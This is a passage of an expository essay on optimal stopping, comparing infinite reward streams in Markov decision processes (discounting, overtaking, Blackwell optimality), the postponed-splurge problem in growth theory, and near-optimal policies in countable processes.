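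The agent who ruins herself in this way follows what stopping theorists call a one-stage look-ahead rule. She stops only when stopping now is at least as good as stopping after one more step. Another chapter of Ferguson's book, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, shows that this rule is optimal for one class of problems with a last step, and that extending the result to endless problems requires further conditions. If the coin game allowed at most nine flips, flipping until the end would be the best plan, but the same rule guarantees ruin when there is no last flip.

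### When waiting is risky

The owner of the wine may have a better reason to drink it if the bottle might break. Suppose the wine is worth t units after t years, and the bottle breaks at a constant hazard rate of h per year. The chance that it survives for t years is e^(−ht), so a plan to drink it then has an expected value of t × e^(−ht).

This expected value is highest when t = 1/h. After t years, waiting a little longer raises the wine's value at a proportional rate of 1/t, while the risk of losing it stays at h, so waiting is worthwhile as long as 1/t is larger than h. If the hazard is 2 per cent, she should drink the wine after 50 years, for an expected value of about 18.4 units. A plan to drink it after 10 years is worth only 8.2, and a plan to wait 100 years is worth 13.5.

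*Applications. Markov Models*, also from Ferguson's book, includes a version in separate steps. A burglar adds to his fortune with each burglary, but if the police catch him, he loses everything and has to retire. If each burglary brings in one unit and he has a 98 per cent chance of escaping, he should retire once he has 0.98/0.02 = 49 units. Another burglary would then give him a 98 per cent chance of having 50 units, for an expected fortune of exactly 49.

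An agent who faces no accidents but values later rewards less can use the same calculation. *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (2024) explains that, under suitable assumptions, the problem of stopping before an unknown end date is equivalent to one in which the agent discounts each reward by the chance of surviving to collect it. An immortal who discounts the future at 2 per cent a year should therefore also drink the wine after 50 years.

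If the wine's value has a ceiling, even a tiny daily risk of losing the bottle is enough to give the agent a reason to stop waiting. Suppose the wine is worth n/(n + 1) after n days and the bottle has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking each day. Planning to open it on day 99 or day 100 then gives the same expected value, and any other day gives less.

Landesman's trustees may get no such answer, because their money can grow exponentially. Suppose it grows at 5 per cent a year and there is a 2 per cent hazard each year that a lawsuit or a dishonest manager wipes out the trust. The expected sum still grows at 3 per cent a year. After a century it is about 20 times the original amount, although the trust has only a 14 per cent chance of still existing. Waiting longer always increases both the expected sum and the chance of ending with nothing, much as in the coin game.

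If the hazard were also 5 per cent, the trustees could spend the money at any time, since every date would have the same expected value. (The first condition fails in this case too, which confirms that a best rule can exist without it.) If the hazard were higher than 5 per cent, they should spend the money at once. So a risk of loss determines when to spend only if it eventually exceeds the growth rate. Over very long periods this seems likely, because no investment can grow faster than the economy around it for ever. But trustees who rely on this have to judge when growth will slow, and they may reasonably conclude that it won't for centuries.

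### Paying for each look

The agent may instead be waiting for a lucky find. Suppose each draw offers her a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and she loses c each time she draws. She can draw as often as she likes, but must accept or reject each value when she sees it.

If she rejects a value, she is back where she started, apart from the money she has already spent. The same acceptance level z is therefore right at every draw. At that level, the expected gain from one more draw must equal its cost. A new value beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The level therefore solves

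(1 − z)²/2 = c,

which gives z = 1 − √(2c) as long as c is no more than 1/2.

If each draw takes 0.02 off her final value, she should accept any value of at least 0.8. One draw in five reaches that level, so on average she makes five draws and loses 0.1. The value she accepts averages 0.9, so she ends up with 0.8 on average. In general, the lowest value she should accept equals the expected net value of the whole search.

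| Cost per draw | Acceptance level | Average number of draws | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.001 |

Each time the cost falls by a factor of 100, the search becomes ten times as long. As the cost approaches zero, the search lengthens without limit, and when draws are free there is no best rule. *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* states that a best rule still exists if the highest value itself has a positive probability. For example, if one draw in a thousand gave exactly 1, the agent could wait for it, which would take a thousand draws on average.

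Being able to return to a value she rejected earlier makes no difference, because her acceptance level never changes and a value that was too low before is still too low. Many people instead lower their standards as they tire, and wish they had taken the first house. They may be right to lower them if they are running out of money or learning that good houses are rarer than they thought, but the calculation assumes neither.

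A cost for each draw doesn't always give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose that for every number x above 1, an offer exceeds x with probability 1/x. The average offer is then infinite. Whatever offer the agent already has, the expected gain from another draw is also infinite, so no finite cost would make it worth stopping.

Some offers fall between this case and the ordinary one, with a finite average but an infinite variance. They violate the first condition, and Ferguson (2009), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, describes excluding them as customary. The equation still gives an acceptance level for them, and in 1970 Herbert Robbins proved that using this level is best among rules whose expected losses are finite. But some other rules have both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so they have no expected value. Ferguson asks in his textbook whether anyone would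 prefer such a gamble to losing $100 for certain, and he keeps the first condition to avoid the question.

### Searching without knowing the odds

These calculations require the agent to know how likely each value is, but sometimes she can manage without knowing this. American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* (2009) describes a game with 100 cards, each with a number on its hidden side. The player turns them over one at a time and wins if she stops at the highest number. A simple strategy is to let the first 50 cards go by and then stop at the next number that beats all the earlier ones. She is sure to win if the second-highest number is in the first half and the highest is in the second, which happens about a quarter of the time. John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller proved that the best strategy is to let 37 cards go by instead.

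This strategy uses only the ranking of the numbers, not their size, but the player must know how many cards there are. With 1,000 cards, she should let about 370 go by before she starts choosing. If the supply were endless, the strategy would give her no point at which to start.

Other researchers assume that the agent knows the general shape of the distribution. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* describes a rule that Petruccelli devised in 1985 for values that follow a bell curve with an unknown average and spread. The number of draws is again finite, and as it increases, the ratio of the rule's average result to the average highest value approaches one.

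*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) assumes that the agent knows almost nothing about the several boxes she can open. Each contains either a prize or nothing, and she considers every pattern of prizes possible. She measures her regret against what someone who knew the contents would have got, and she chooses a search rule that minimizes her largest possible regret.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 units and opening a box costs 1. If there is only one box, the agent should open it with probability 0.9. Her expected regret is then 0.9 whether the box is full or empty. Now suppose there are 20 identical boxes. Even if she were certain that exactly one of them held a prize, she would have to open 10.5 boxes on average to find it. That would cost more than the prize is worth, so she opens none.

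Auster and Che find that adding boxes makes the agent less willing to start searching if each new box costs at least as much to open as the cheapest existing one. They use this to explain why shoppers sometimes buy less when they have more choice. So an agent who guards against the worst case can fail in the opposite way from the owner of the wine, ending up with nothing because she never starts looking.

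Her caution loses her a lot if the boxes are better than she fears. Under a rule the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979, an agent who knows the odds gives each box a reservation value, the acceptance level z for that box. If each box has an independent one-in-five chance of holding the prize, its reservation value is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5. She should then keep opening boxes, however many there are, until she finds a prize.

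An agent can also learn the odds as she searches. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to language models. In the common Best-of-N method, a model writes a fixed number of answers and the one with the highest score is kept. The paper's algorithm instead applies a penalty for each answer and learns from the scores so far when to stop. In experiments on two datasets, it matched the results of Best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers on average. It saves answers by weighing the likely gain from another one against the penalty. If there were no penalty and scores could always rise, learning the odds would give the algorithm no reason to stop.

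### Why this deadline and not the next?

An agent can set a deadline even when waiting carries no penalty. A stopping problem with a last step always has a best rule, which she can find by working backwards from the end. Suppose she may make only ten draws between 0 and 1. If she reaches the tenth draw, she must accept its value, which is 0.5 on average, so at the ninth draw she should accept anything above 0.5. With two draws left she can expect 0.625, so at the eighth draw she should accept anything above that. Repeating this calculation back to the first draw gives an expected value of about 0.861 for the whole search.

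With eleven draws the search would be worth about 0.871, and with twelve it would be worth more. So the deadline gives her a best rule for searching, but choosing the deadline is another choice in which every option is worse than the next. She loses little by choosing any large number of draws, because the values have a ceiling. In Vallentyne's puzzle the values have no ceiling, so setting a deadline there raises the same problem as the number-naming game.

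Schmidtz's owner, who decides to drink her wine on New Year's Eve, also has to keep to her decision. When the day comes, the wine will be better if she waits another day, and waiting will be no riskier than before. Unless she can bind herself, she has the same reason to wait past the deadline that she had to wait before it. An owner who chose year 50 because of a 2 per cent hazard doesn't have this problem. If the bottle survives that long, another year would add about 2 per cent to its value but carry a 2 per cent risk of losing it, so she will still have no reason to wait.

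We can tell a well-founded stopping date from an arbitrary one by asking why the agent would need to bind herself to it. If the only reason is that she expects to prefer a later date when the time comes, the date depends on her commitment and not on anything about the options. The need to stop at some point can justify keeping to that date, but it would have justified the following day just as well.

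Donors who limit the life of their foundations have chosen the end date in several ways. The Capital Research Center (1998) discusses the Julius Rosenwald Fund and the Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust as examples of setting a termination date, and the Jacobs Family Foundation as an example of basing one on the lifetimes of heirs. A date based on lifetimes needn't be arbitrary. If a donor wants people who knew her to decide how to spend the money, she has good reason to have it spent before they die, even if waiting longer would make it grow. But money spent after their deaths is then worth less to her, so her options no longer improve forever.

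## How can endless streams of reward be compared?

A foundation that makes grants every year never has to decide when to spend everything, but its trustees must compare endless series of results whose totals may all be infinite.

Mathematicians study such choices as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and, for each state, a set of actions. In every period the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on both. The process then moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions, even though it goes on for ever.

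Suppose an immortal worker must choose permanently between two jobs. Job A gives her 3 units of utility in the first period, then 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on. Job B gives her 2 units in every period. As a Markov decision process, this has four states: the one where she chooses, two that job A alternates between, and one for job B. She chooses only in the first state, so there are two policies.

If she adds up her rewards forever, both jobs have an infinite total, and so does a job that pays 1 unit once every thousand periods. Vallentyne raises this puzzle by comparing two units of value in every period with one unit in every period. The first seems clearly better, but the totals are the same infinity. Comparing totals therefore makes far too many options best, unlike in the number-naming game, where no option is best.

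### Comparing the two jobs

Several criteria use job A's lead, which is its total so far minus job B's. The totals are 3 and 2 after one period, 3 and 4 after two, and 7 and 6 after three, so the lead alternates between +1 and −1 for ever.

Other criteria use a discount factor β between 0 and 1, so that a reward t periods from now counts βᵗ times as much as the same reward now. Job A's discounted lead is

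1 − 2β + 2β² − 2β³ + … = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

This is positive for every β below 1 and approaches 0 as β approaches 1. In the table, rₜ is the reward in period t, starting from period 0.

| Criterion | What it compares | Job A against job B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + … | A is better |
| Long-run average | The limit of (r₀ + … + rₜ)/(t + 1) | Tie at 2 |
| Bias | The sum of each reward's excess over the long-run average | Tie at 0 |
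| Catching-up | Whether the lead is at least 0 from some period onwards | No verdict |
| Overtaking | Whether the lead is above 0 from some period onwards | No verdict |
| Average overtaking | Whether the average of the leads so far has a limit of at least 0 | Tie |
| Sensitive discounting | The limit of the discounted lead divided by (1 − β)ᵈ, as β approaches 1 | Tie if d is −1 or 0; A is better if d is 1 or more |
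| Blackwell optimality | The discounted lead for every β close enough to 1 | A is better |

The discounted sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. It includes every reward but gives very little weight to distant ones. If β is 0.9, a reward 100 periods away has less than 0.00003 times the weight of an immediate one. The choice of β can also change which option ranks higher. Suppose job C pays nothing for ten periods and 3 units in every period after that. Its discounted sum is 3β¹⁰/(1 − β), while job B's is 2/(1 − β), so C ranks higher only if β is above about 0.96.

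The long-run average has the opposite fault. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that it ignores any reward the agent collects in finite time. If job A began with a loss of a million units, its average would still be 2. Some streams have no long-run average. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) consider an agent who can choose a reward of 0 or 1 in each period. If she takes 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times and so on, her average keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds. Theorists then have to use the highest or lowest level that the average keeps returning to.

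Bias breaks ties between policies with the best average by counting some of what the average ignores. A job that pays 5 units once and then 2 forever has the same average as job B, but its bias is 3. For job A, the running sum of the excesses alternates between +1 and −1, so it has no limit. The usual remedy is to average the running sums, which gives 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and so on. These averages approach 0, so job A ties with job B. Average overtaking averages the lead in the same way, with the same result. Both criteria ignore any advantage whose average approaches 0.

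The catching-up and overtaking criteria avoid infinite sums by comparing totals up to each date. In Vallentyne's puzzle, they rank two units per period above one, because the total is higher from the start. Early losses don't affect the ranking if a stream later recovers them. But the criteria can't rank jobs A and B, since neither job's total stays ahead.

They also depend on the order of the rewards. Vallentyne compares the streams 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first gives one more unit in the second period and the same in every other, so its running total stays one unit ahead from then on. Yet both streams contain the same rewards in a different order. Someone who thinks timing never matters should call them equal, but she would then have to deny that an extra unit makes a stream better.

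Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, propose comparing streams by the limit of the discounted lead as β approaches 1. They show that this criterion ranks more pairs than overtaking or catching-up. One such pair is jobs A and B, which tie because the limit is 0. They also introduce a principle about compensation for postponing a stream. For example, if the stream 4, 0, 4, 0, … is delayed by one period, their criterion implies that giving the worker 2 units in that period makes up for the delay. According to the forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, Jonsson has also shown that the criterion can compare any two streams from a finite Markov decision process.

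Job A's small discounted lead vanishes as β approaches 1. Arthur Veinott's sensitive discounting, introduced in 1969, divides the lead by (1 − β)ᵈ before taking the limit. When d is 1, the result is 1/(1 + β), which approaches 1/2, so A beats B. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, explain that a d of −1 gives the long-run average and a d of 0 gives bias. Larger values of d detect smaller advantages. A policy that is optimal for every d is Blackwell-optimal, which means it has the highest discounted sum for every β close enough to 1.

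### The feast that society keeps postponing

Economists ran into these problems when they asked how much a society should save. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey tried to answer that question without discounting the utility of later generations. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a conference, mentions that Ramsey and the economist Roy Harrod both objected to any such discounting.

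Without discounting, the sum of utilities is infinite for many plans. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) describes two remedies. The first, Ramsey's, was to minimise the total amount by which generations fall short of "bliss", the highest attainable utility. In 1965 the economist Tjalling Koopmans replaced bliss with the golden rule, the highest level of utility that a society can sustain for ever. The second remedy is the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in the same year. Neither remedy ranks one of jobs A and B above the other. If we measure job A's rewards from a reference level of 2, as Koopmans might, the running total never settles.

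Koopmans found that an optimal plan can exist without discounting if each generation counts equally, whatever its size. But if each person counts equally and the population keeps growing, his model has no optimal plan.

The reason is that a growing population makes it worthwhile to postpone the benefits of saving. At the golden rule, a little extra capital per person produces just enough extra output to provide the same extra capital for each additional person. Suppose each person alive today gives up a small amount to build up this extra capital. Later generations can pass it on while giving up almost nothing, until one of them consumes it. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, about seven times as many people will be alive to enjoy the extra consumption in a century, and more than fifty times as many in two centuries. Koopmans writes that delaying the reward further always increases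 utility. He later called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". It has the same structure as EverBetter Wine, except that the people who postpone consumption are not the people who would eventually enjoy it.

Even with a constant population, an overtaking-optimal plan may not exist. *Non-existence of optimal programs in continuous time* (2016) recounts that David Gale showed in 1967 that such a plan isn't guaranteed if several levels of capital satisfy the golden rule. In 1970 William Brock proved that a unique golden rule is enough to guarantee a plan that meets a weaker standard, called maximality. A plan is maximal if no other plan moves ahead of it for good, so Jobs A and B are both maximal. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* gives convexity assumptions under which both overtaking-optimal and maximal plans exist. But *Non-existence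 of optimal programs for undiscounted growth models in continuous time* (Fabbri and Freni, 2017) presents a convex model with a unique golden rule and no overtaking-optimal plan anywhere near the steady state.

### Gale's cake

In Gale's best-known example, which involves no population or production, an immortal has one cake that never goes stale and decides how much of it to eat in each period. QuantEcon's *Cake Eating I* uses a problem of this kind to introduce the theory of saving. Suppose she gets √x units of utility from eating a share x of the cake in one period, so each further bite in that period adds less than the one before, and that she doesn't discount future utility.

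If she cuts the cake into N equal slices and eats one per period, her total utility is N × √(1/N) = √N. One slice gives her 1 unit, 100 slices give her 10, and 10,000 slices give her 100. More slices are always better, but each slice shrinks towards nothing as N increases. In the limit, she eats nothing in any period and gets no utility, so the cake has a jump at infinity, as Satan's apple does.

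Better plans take longer to overtake worse ones. After 100 periods, the plan with 100 slices has given her 10 units and the plan with 10,000 slices only 1. The second plan doesn't move ahead until after period 1,000.

She can also get infinite total utility from the cake by eating slices in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The slices add up to one cake, but their utilities are in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these grows without limit. No plan has a higher total, but another plan can still overtake this one. Its first two slices are about 61 and 15 per cent of the cake. If she ate 38 per cent in each of the first two periods instead, she would gain about 0.06 units of utility and lose nothing later.

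The same change improves any plan with two unequal slices, so a plan that nothing overtakes must have equal slices in every period. The only plan with equal slices is to eat nothing, and every other plan overtakes it. Therefore no plan is maximal, let alone best.

### Why finite processes have a Blackwell-optimal policy

A slice of the cake can be any of infinitely many sizes. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy.

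Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a two-step proof that considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, because for each discount factor β, at least one of them is optimal. The value of such a policy in each state equals the immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in β. The difference between two policies' values in the same state is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is always zero, it is zero for only finitely many β.

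In the second step, a finite process has only finitely many of these policies, so their ranking changes at only finitely many values of β. Above the largest of these values, the ranking is fixed, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as β approaches 1.

The ranking of jobs B and C changes only once, at a discount factor of about 0.96, and the ranking of jobs A and B never changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the general pattern: the possible discount factors fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal throughout the last segment. It also always has the best long-run average, so the agent doesn't sacrifice the distant future for an early gain.

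*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to AI models that reason before they answer. Each problem ends after finitely many steps, so a single threshold below 1 works for any finite collection of problems. When the discount factor is between that threshold and 1, the best policy has the highest chance of success and, among equally successful policies, the shortest reasoning.

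### How close to 1 is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They show that every finite process has such a threshold below 1. An agent who knew the threshold could pick any larger β and solve an ordinary discounted problem.

The threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a process that shows why. One version has ten states. In the first state, the agent can stay there with a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and accept a one in ten chance of moving to the second. From each later state except the last, she has a one in ten chance of moving to the next state, and otherwise she returns to the first. In the last state, she receives a reward of −1 at every step forever.

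If she collects the unit every time, she will eventually end up in the last state, and her long-run average is −1. Staying put gives her an average of 0, so that is the Blackwell-optimal policy. But each unit has only a one in a billion chance of sending her straight to the last state. With a β of 0.999999, being there for ever is worth about −1 million, so the risk lowers her expected total by only about 0.001 units, and she takes the unit. She refuses it only if β is above roughly 0.999999999.

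Allamigeon and colleagues also prove a bound on how close to 1 β needs to be. For any process with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it is enough for β to be within about one part in 1.85 trillion of 1. Their results also cover games in which each state belongs to one of two opponents.

Weaker criteria can require much less patience. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gave the first bounds for sensitive discounting beyond the long-run average, and Allamigeon and colleagues improved them. In a ten-state process with the same rewards and no randomness, a β above about 0.9985 guarantees the best long-run average.

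Standard methods for solving a discounted problem take a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − β), so a threshold of 0.999999999 could mean billions of steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention another method, which would find a Blackwell-optimal policy for ten states by solving 33 linear programs in sequence, but in 2023 they knew of no public implementation.

### When the agent doesn't know the odds

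Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, she knows only that they lie in some set, and she judges each policy by its worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a Blackwell-optimal policy may then not exist, even with three states and two actions.

The construction starts with a single action. The first state gives a reward of 0, and in each period the process leaves it with an unknown probability α. The process then stays for ever in either a harmless state, with reward 0, or a bad state, with reward −1. The probability that it ends up in the bad state can be anything up to 1 − α. A smaller α allows a higher probability of ending up there, but if α is 0 the process never leaves the first state and the average is 0. The long-run average can therefore be as close to −1 as we like but never reach it, so there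 is no worst case.

With discounting there is a worst case, because a bad end matters less if it comes later. When β is 0.99 the worst α is about 0.09, and when β is 0.9999 it is about 0.01. As β approaches 1, the worst α approaches 0.

Now suppose the agent has two actions, each with its own set of possible probabilities, and the edges of the two sets cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. Each time the worst cases pass a crossing, the other action becomes better. The best action therefore keeps switching as the discount factor β approaches 1, with no last segment on which one action stays best.

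The failure is mild in practice. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for any margin, however small, some policy stays within that margin of the best discounted result per period once β is close enough to 1. They also prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if simple enough functions define the set of probabilities, which is true of virtually all the sets people use.

Those reassurances assume that the uncertainty about one action is separate from the uncertainty about another. If a single unknown probability p affects both, even the best long-run average may be impossible to achieve. In another of their examples, an agent gets no reward until she reaches a good state, which gives a reward of 1 for ever. She can jump, which takes her there with probability p and otherwise to a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. Or she can wait, which takes her to the good state with probability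 1 − p and otherwise leaves her where she is.

No policy guarantees her an average of 1. If she always waits and p is 1, she gets nothing, and if she might ever jump, then for some values of p she risks landing in the wrong state. But jumping with a probability of 0.01 in each period guarantees an average of at least 0.99 whatever p is, and a smaller positive probability guarantees more.

### Does discounting solve the problem or change the preferences?

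A discount factor sometimes describes part of the agent's situation, such as the risk that a bottle of EverBetter Wine will break. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in other cases people introduce the factor only to make an algorithm work.

An agent who cares equally about every period can use discounting to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, since she needn't commit to a particular β. But Blackwell optimality doesn't treat every period equally. Suppose job D pays 1, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Its running total is one unit behind job B's after the first period, one unit ahead after the second, and so on for ever. Its discounted lead over B is −(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is negative, so the criterion ranks D below B, which it ranks below A. Average overtaking treats all three as equal. Job A ranks first only because it is ahead first. Someone indifferent to timing has no reason to prefer it for that,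 though using the criterion to break a tie does no harm.

The splurge is a harder case, because a society that refuses to discount has no optimal plan. Koopmans thought this showed that an open-ended future imposes "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought", and he called the last section of his paper "Adjusting preferences to opportunities". He is right if he means that we have to decide somehow. But the lack of an optimal plan doesn't show that later people matter less, just as the number-naming game doesn't show that it is wrong to want more utility.

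Shiell adjusts the preferences differently, by ruling out any plan in which consumption per person ever falls. Nobody can save up for a period of high consumption, because consumption would have to fall afterwards. In the best remaining plan, consumption rises steadily to the golden rule level. This approach treats people equally whenever they live. But Shiell acknowledges that more consumption is no longer always better, since a generation that could safely consume a little extra for a while must decline it.

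Discounting also gives the owner of the cake a best plan, which is to eat, in each period, a share of 1 − β² of whatever is left. With a β of 0.9 she first eats 19 per cent of the cake, and with a β of 0.99 about 2 per cent. Her total undiscounted utility is about 4.4 units with a β of 0.9, 14.1 with 0.99 and 44.7 with 0.999. By her own standards, she always does better with a β closer to 1, but with a β of exactly 1 she has no best plan. Unless something else about her situation fixes β, choosing it poses the same problem as the number-naming game.

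## How good can a policy be when no policy is optimal?

Blackwell's theorem relies on the fact that only finitely many policies need comparing in a finite process. With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy, even for an agent who collects just one reward and doesn't mind how long she waits for it.

### Cash or continue

The earlier stopping problem is an example. It gives a reward of n/(n + 1) units for stopping at step n, and nothing for never stopping. As a decision process, it has states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n, the agent can either collect the reward, which ends the process, or continue to state n + 1.

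The value of a state is the smallest number that no policy's expected reward from that state exceeds. From any state, the agent can continue to a state N as far ahead as she likes and collect N/(N + 1), so every state has a value of 1. No policy attains this value, because every reward is below 1, and so is any average of rewards.

A policy is ε-optimal from a state if its expected reward from there is within ε of the state's value. Cashing in at state n falls short of that value by 1/(n + 1), which is at most ε when n is at least 1/ε − 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent may cash in at state 99 or later.

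A policy's choices also matter in states the agent doesn't expect to reach. Suppose one policy cashes in only at state 99, and another cashes in at state 99 and every later state. Both give her 0.99 from state 1. But from state 100, the first makes her continue for ever, while the second gives her 100/101 at once, so only the second is ε-optimal from every state.

*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Markov decision processes), by Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), gives an example with the same structure in which an agent climbs a ladder. The higher she climbs before turning off, the better her chance of reaching a target, but she never reaches it if she never turns off. Three states are enough for such an example if the agent has infinitely many actions. In Hill's *Goal problems in gambling theory* (1999), a gambler may choose any probability below 1 of reaching her goal, and she is ruined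 for good if she misses it.

### When the rewards have no ceiling

Now suppose cashing in at state n gives a reward of n units. Every state then has infinite value, and no choice of ε distinguishes cashing in at state 100 from cashing in at state one billion, since both fall infinitely short of that value.

A randomised policy can have an infinite expected reward, like the coin-toss lottery in the number-naming game. Suppose the agent cashes in with probability 1/(n + 1) whenever she is in state n. Starting from state 1, she cashes in at state n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which adds 1/(n + 1) to her expected reward, and these amounts sum to infinity. But she leaves with a single unit half the time, so attaining the value is a poor test of a policy here.

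The agent can instead set a target level, such as 100 units, or compare policies directly. As in the number-naming game, she has to justify the target, and comparing policies never gives her a reason to stop looking for a better one.

### Keeping value and collecting it

Much of the theory of such processes comes from gambling. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler with a current fortune and a set of bets she can make with it. Suppose she has $10, needs $20, and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where she wins 18 times in 38. If she bets everything at once, she succeeds about 47 per cent of the time. If she bets a dollar at a time, she succeeds only about 26 per cent of the time, because she makes more bets at odds that favour the house. Hill reports their result that this kind of bold play is optimal whenever the odds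 are no better than even.

Dubins and Savage also divided optimality into two requirements. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. It is thrifty if it never gives up any value, so that what the agent has collected plus the value of her current state stays, on average, at the value she started with. It is equalizing if she eventually collects all the value it preserves. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) applies these requirements to reaching a target before a disaster.

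In the cash-or-continue process with a ceiling, always continuing is thrifty because every state has a value of 1, but it isn't equalizing because the agent never collects anything. Cashing in at state 99 is equalizing, but it isn't thrifty because the agent gives up a value of 1 for a reward of 0.99.

*On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) adds conditions for ε-optimality, which Dubins and Savage had not considered. The definitions suggest that a policy's shortfall is the value it gives up plus the value it preserves but never collects. The policy is ε-optimal if this sum is at most ε. Cashing in at state 99 has a shortfall of 0.01, all of it value given up, while always continuing has a shortfall of 1 because it preserves the whole unit but never collects it.

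### One policy for every state

A policy is stationary if the agent's choice depends only on her current state. Dubins and Savage proved that a gambler with finitely many possible fortunes has a near-optimal stationary policy for reaching a goal. Ornstein extended this in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* (1969) to countably many states (states that can be listed as a first, a second and so on). For any ε > 0, a single stationary policy achieves at least 1 − ε times the value from every state.

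Measuring the shortfall as a proportion makes the theorem stronger. Suppose an agent's best chance of reaching the goal from some state is 0.005. A policy that never tries is within 0.01 of that, but a policy that achieves 99 per cent of the value must give her a chance of at least 0.00495. Peerzada (2024) notes in *Positive Dynamic Programming* that the theorem doesn't extend to uncountably many states.

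Kiefer and colleagues explain Ornstein's proof as a way of gradually plastering over the state space. For the first state, we find a policy that nearly achieves that state's value, and permanently fix the policy's choices in the states where it does well. We then do the same for each of the other states in order, without changing any choice we have already fixed. Each round may reduce the value slightly elsewhere, so we limit the losses in successive rounds to ε/4, ε/8, ε/16 and so on, which keeps the total loss within ε.

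In the cash-or-continue process, the first round might make the agent continue in states 1 to 98 and cash in at 99. A later round for state 100 might make her continue until state 999 and cash in there. The finished policy gets her at least 0.99 wherever she starts.

### When a policy needs a memory

Ornstein's theorem covers an agent who wants to reach a goal once. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent who wants to reach it infinitely often, which computer scientists call a Büchi objective. Suppose, in a story adapted from one of the paper's examples, that a courier wants to keep returning to her base for ever. Before each trip she chooses a route. Route 1 carries a 1/2 chance that she never returns, route 2 a 1/4 chance, and route i a chance of 1/2ⁱ.

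If she always takes route 10, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of disappearing on each trip, so with probability 1 she eventually disappears. Choosing routes at random with the same probabilities each time doesn't prevent this, because every trip then has the same average risk. Finite memory doesn't prevent it either, because one of her finitely many memory states has the smallest risk, and no trip is ever safer than that.

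She can succeed by taking route 4 on her first trip, route 5 on her second, and so on. Her total risk is then at most

1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8,

so she keeps returning for ever with a probability of at least 7/8. If she starts with route 11, her total risk is at most 1 in 1,024. She has to remember how many trips she has made, but if every trip takes the same time, a clock tells her that.

Becoming more cautious isn't always enough. In another of Hill's examples, gamble i reaches the goal with probability 1/2ⁱ, brings ruin with probability 1/3ⁱ, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent who uses each gamble once can expect at most one visit to the goal. She grows cautious so quickly that, with probability 1, her visits eventually end. But she can use each gamble i a total of 2ⁱ times before moving on. As long as she avoids ruin, she can expect one visit for each i, while her risk of ruin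 from gamble i is at most (2/3)ⁱ. If she starts with gamble 15, her total risk of ruin is below 0.7 per cent.

A clock is enough in both examples. In *On the existence of good Markov strategies* (1979), Hill proved that a clock is always enough when the agent has choices in only finitely many states, and asked whether this is true in general. Kiefer and colleagues found a process where it isn't. The agent passes a series of regions and enters the nth with probability 1/n. Inside, she can pursue goals at some risk of disaster or head for the exit more safely. Under a good policy, she takes risks until she has reached one goal in the region, then plays safe until the next region. This requires one bit of memory to record whether she has already reached a goal in the current region.

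In slides also called *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) outline why a clock alone fails. Without the extra bit, the player's risk of disaster in each region is at least 0.008 times her chance of reaching a goal there safely. She can reach infinitely many goals only if these chances add up to infinity over all the regions, but then her risks do too, and disaster is certain. With the bit, she can make her probability of success as close to 1 as she likes.

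The table gives the information that near-optimal policies need when there are countably many states.

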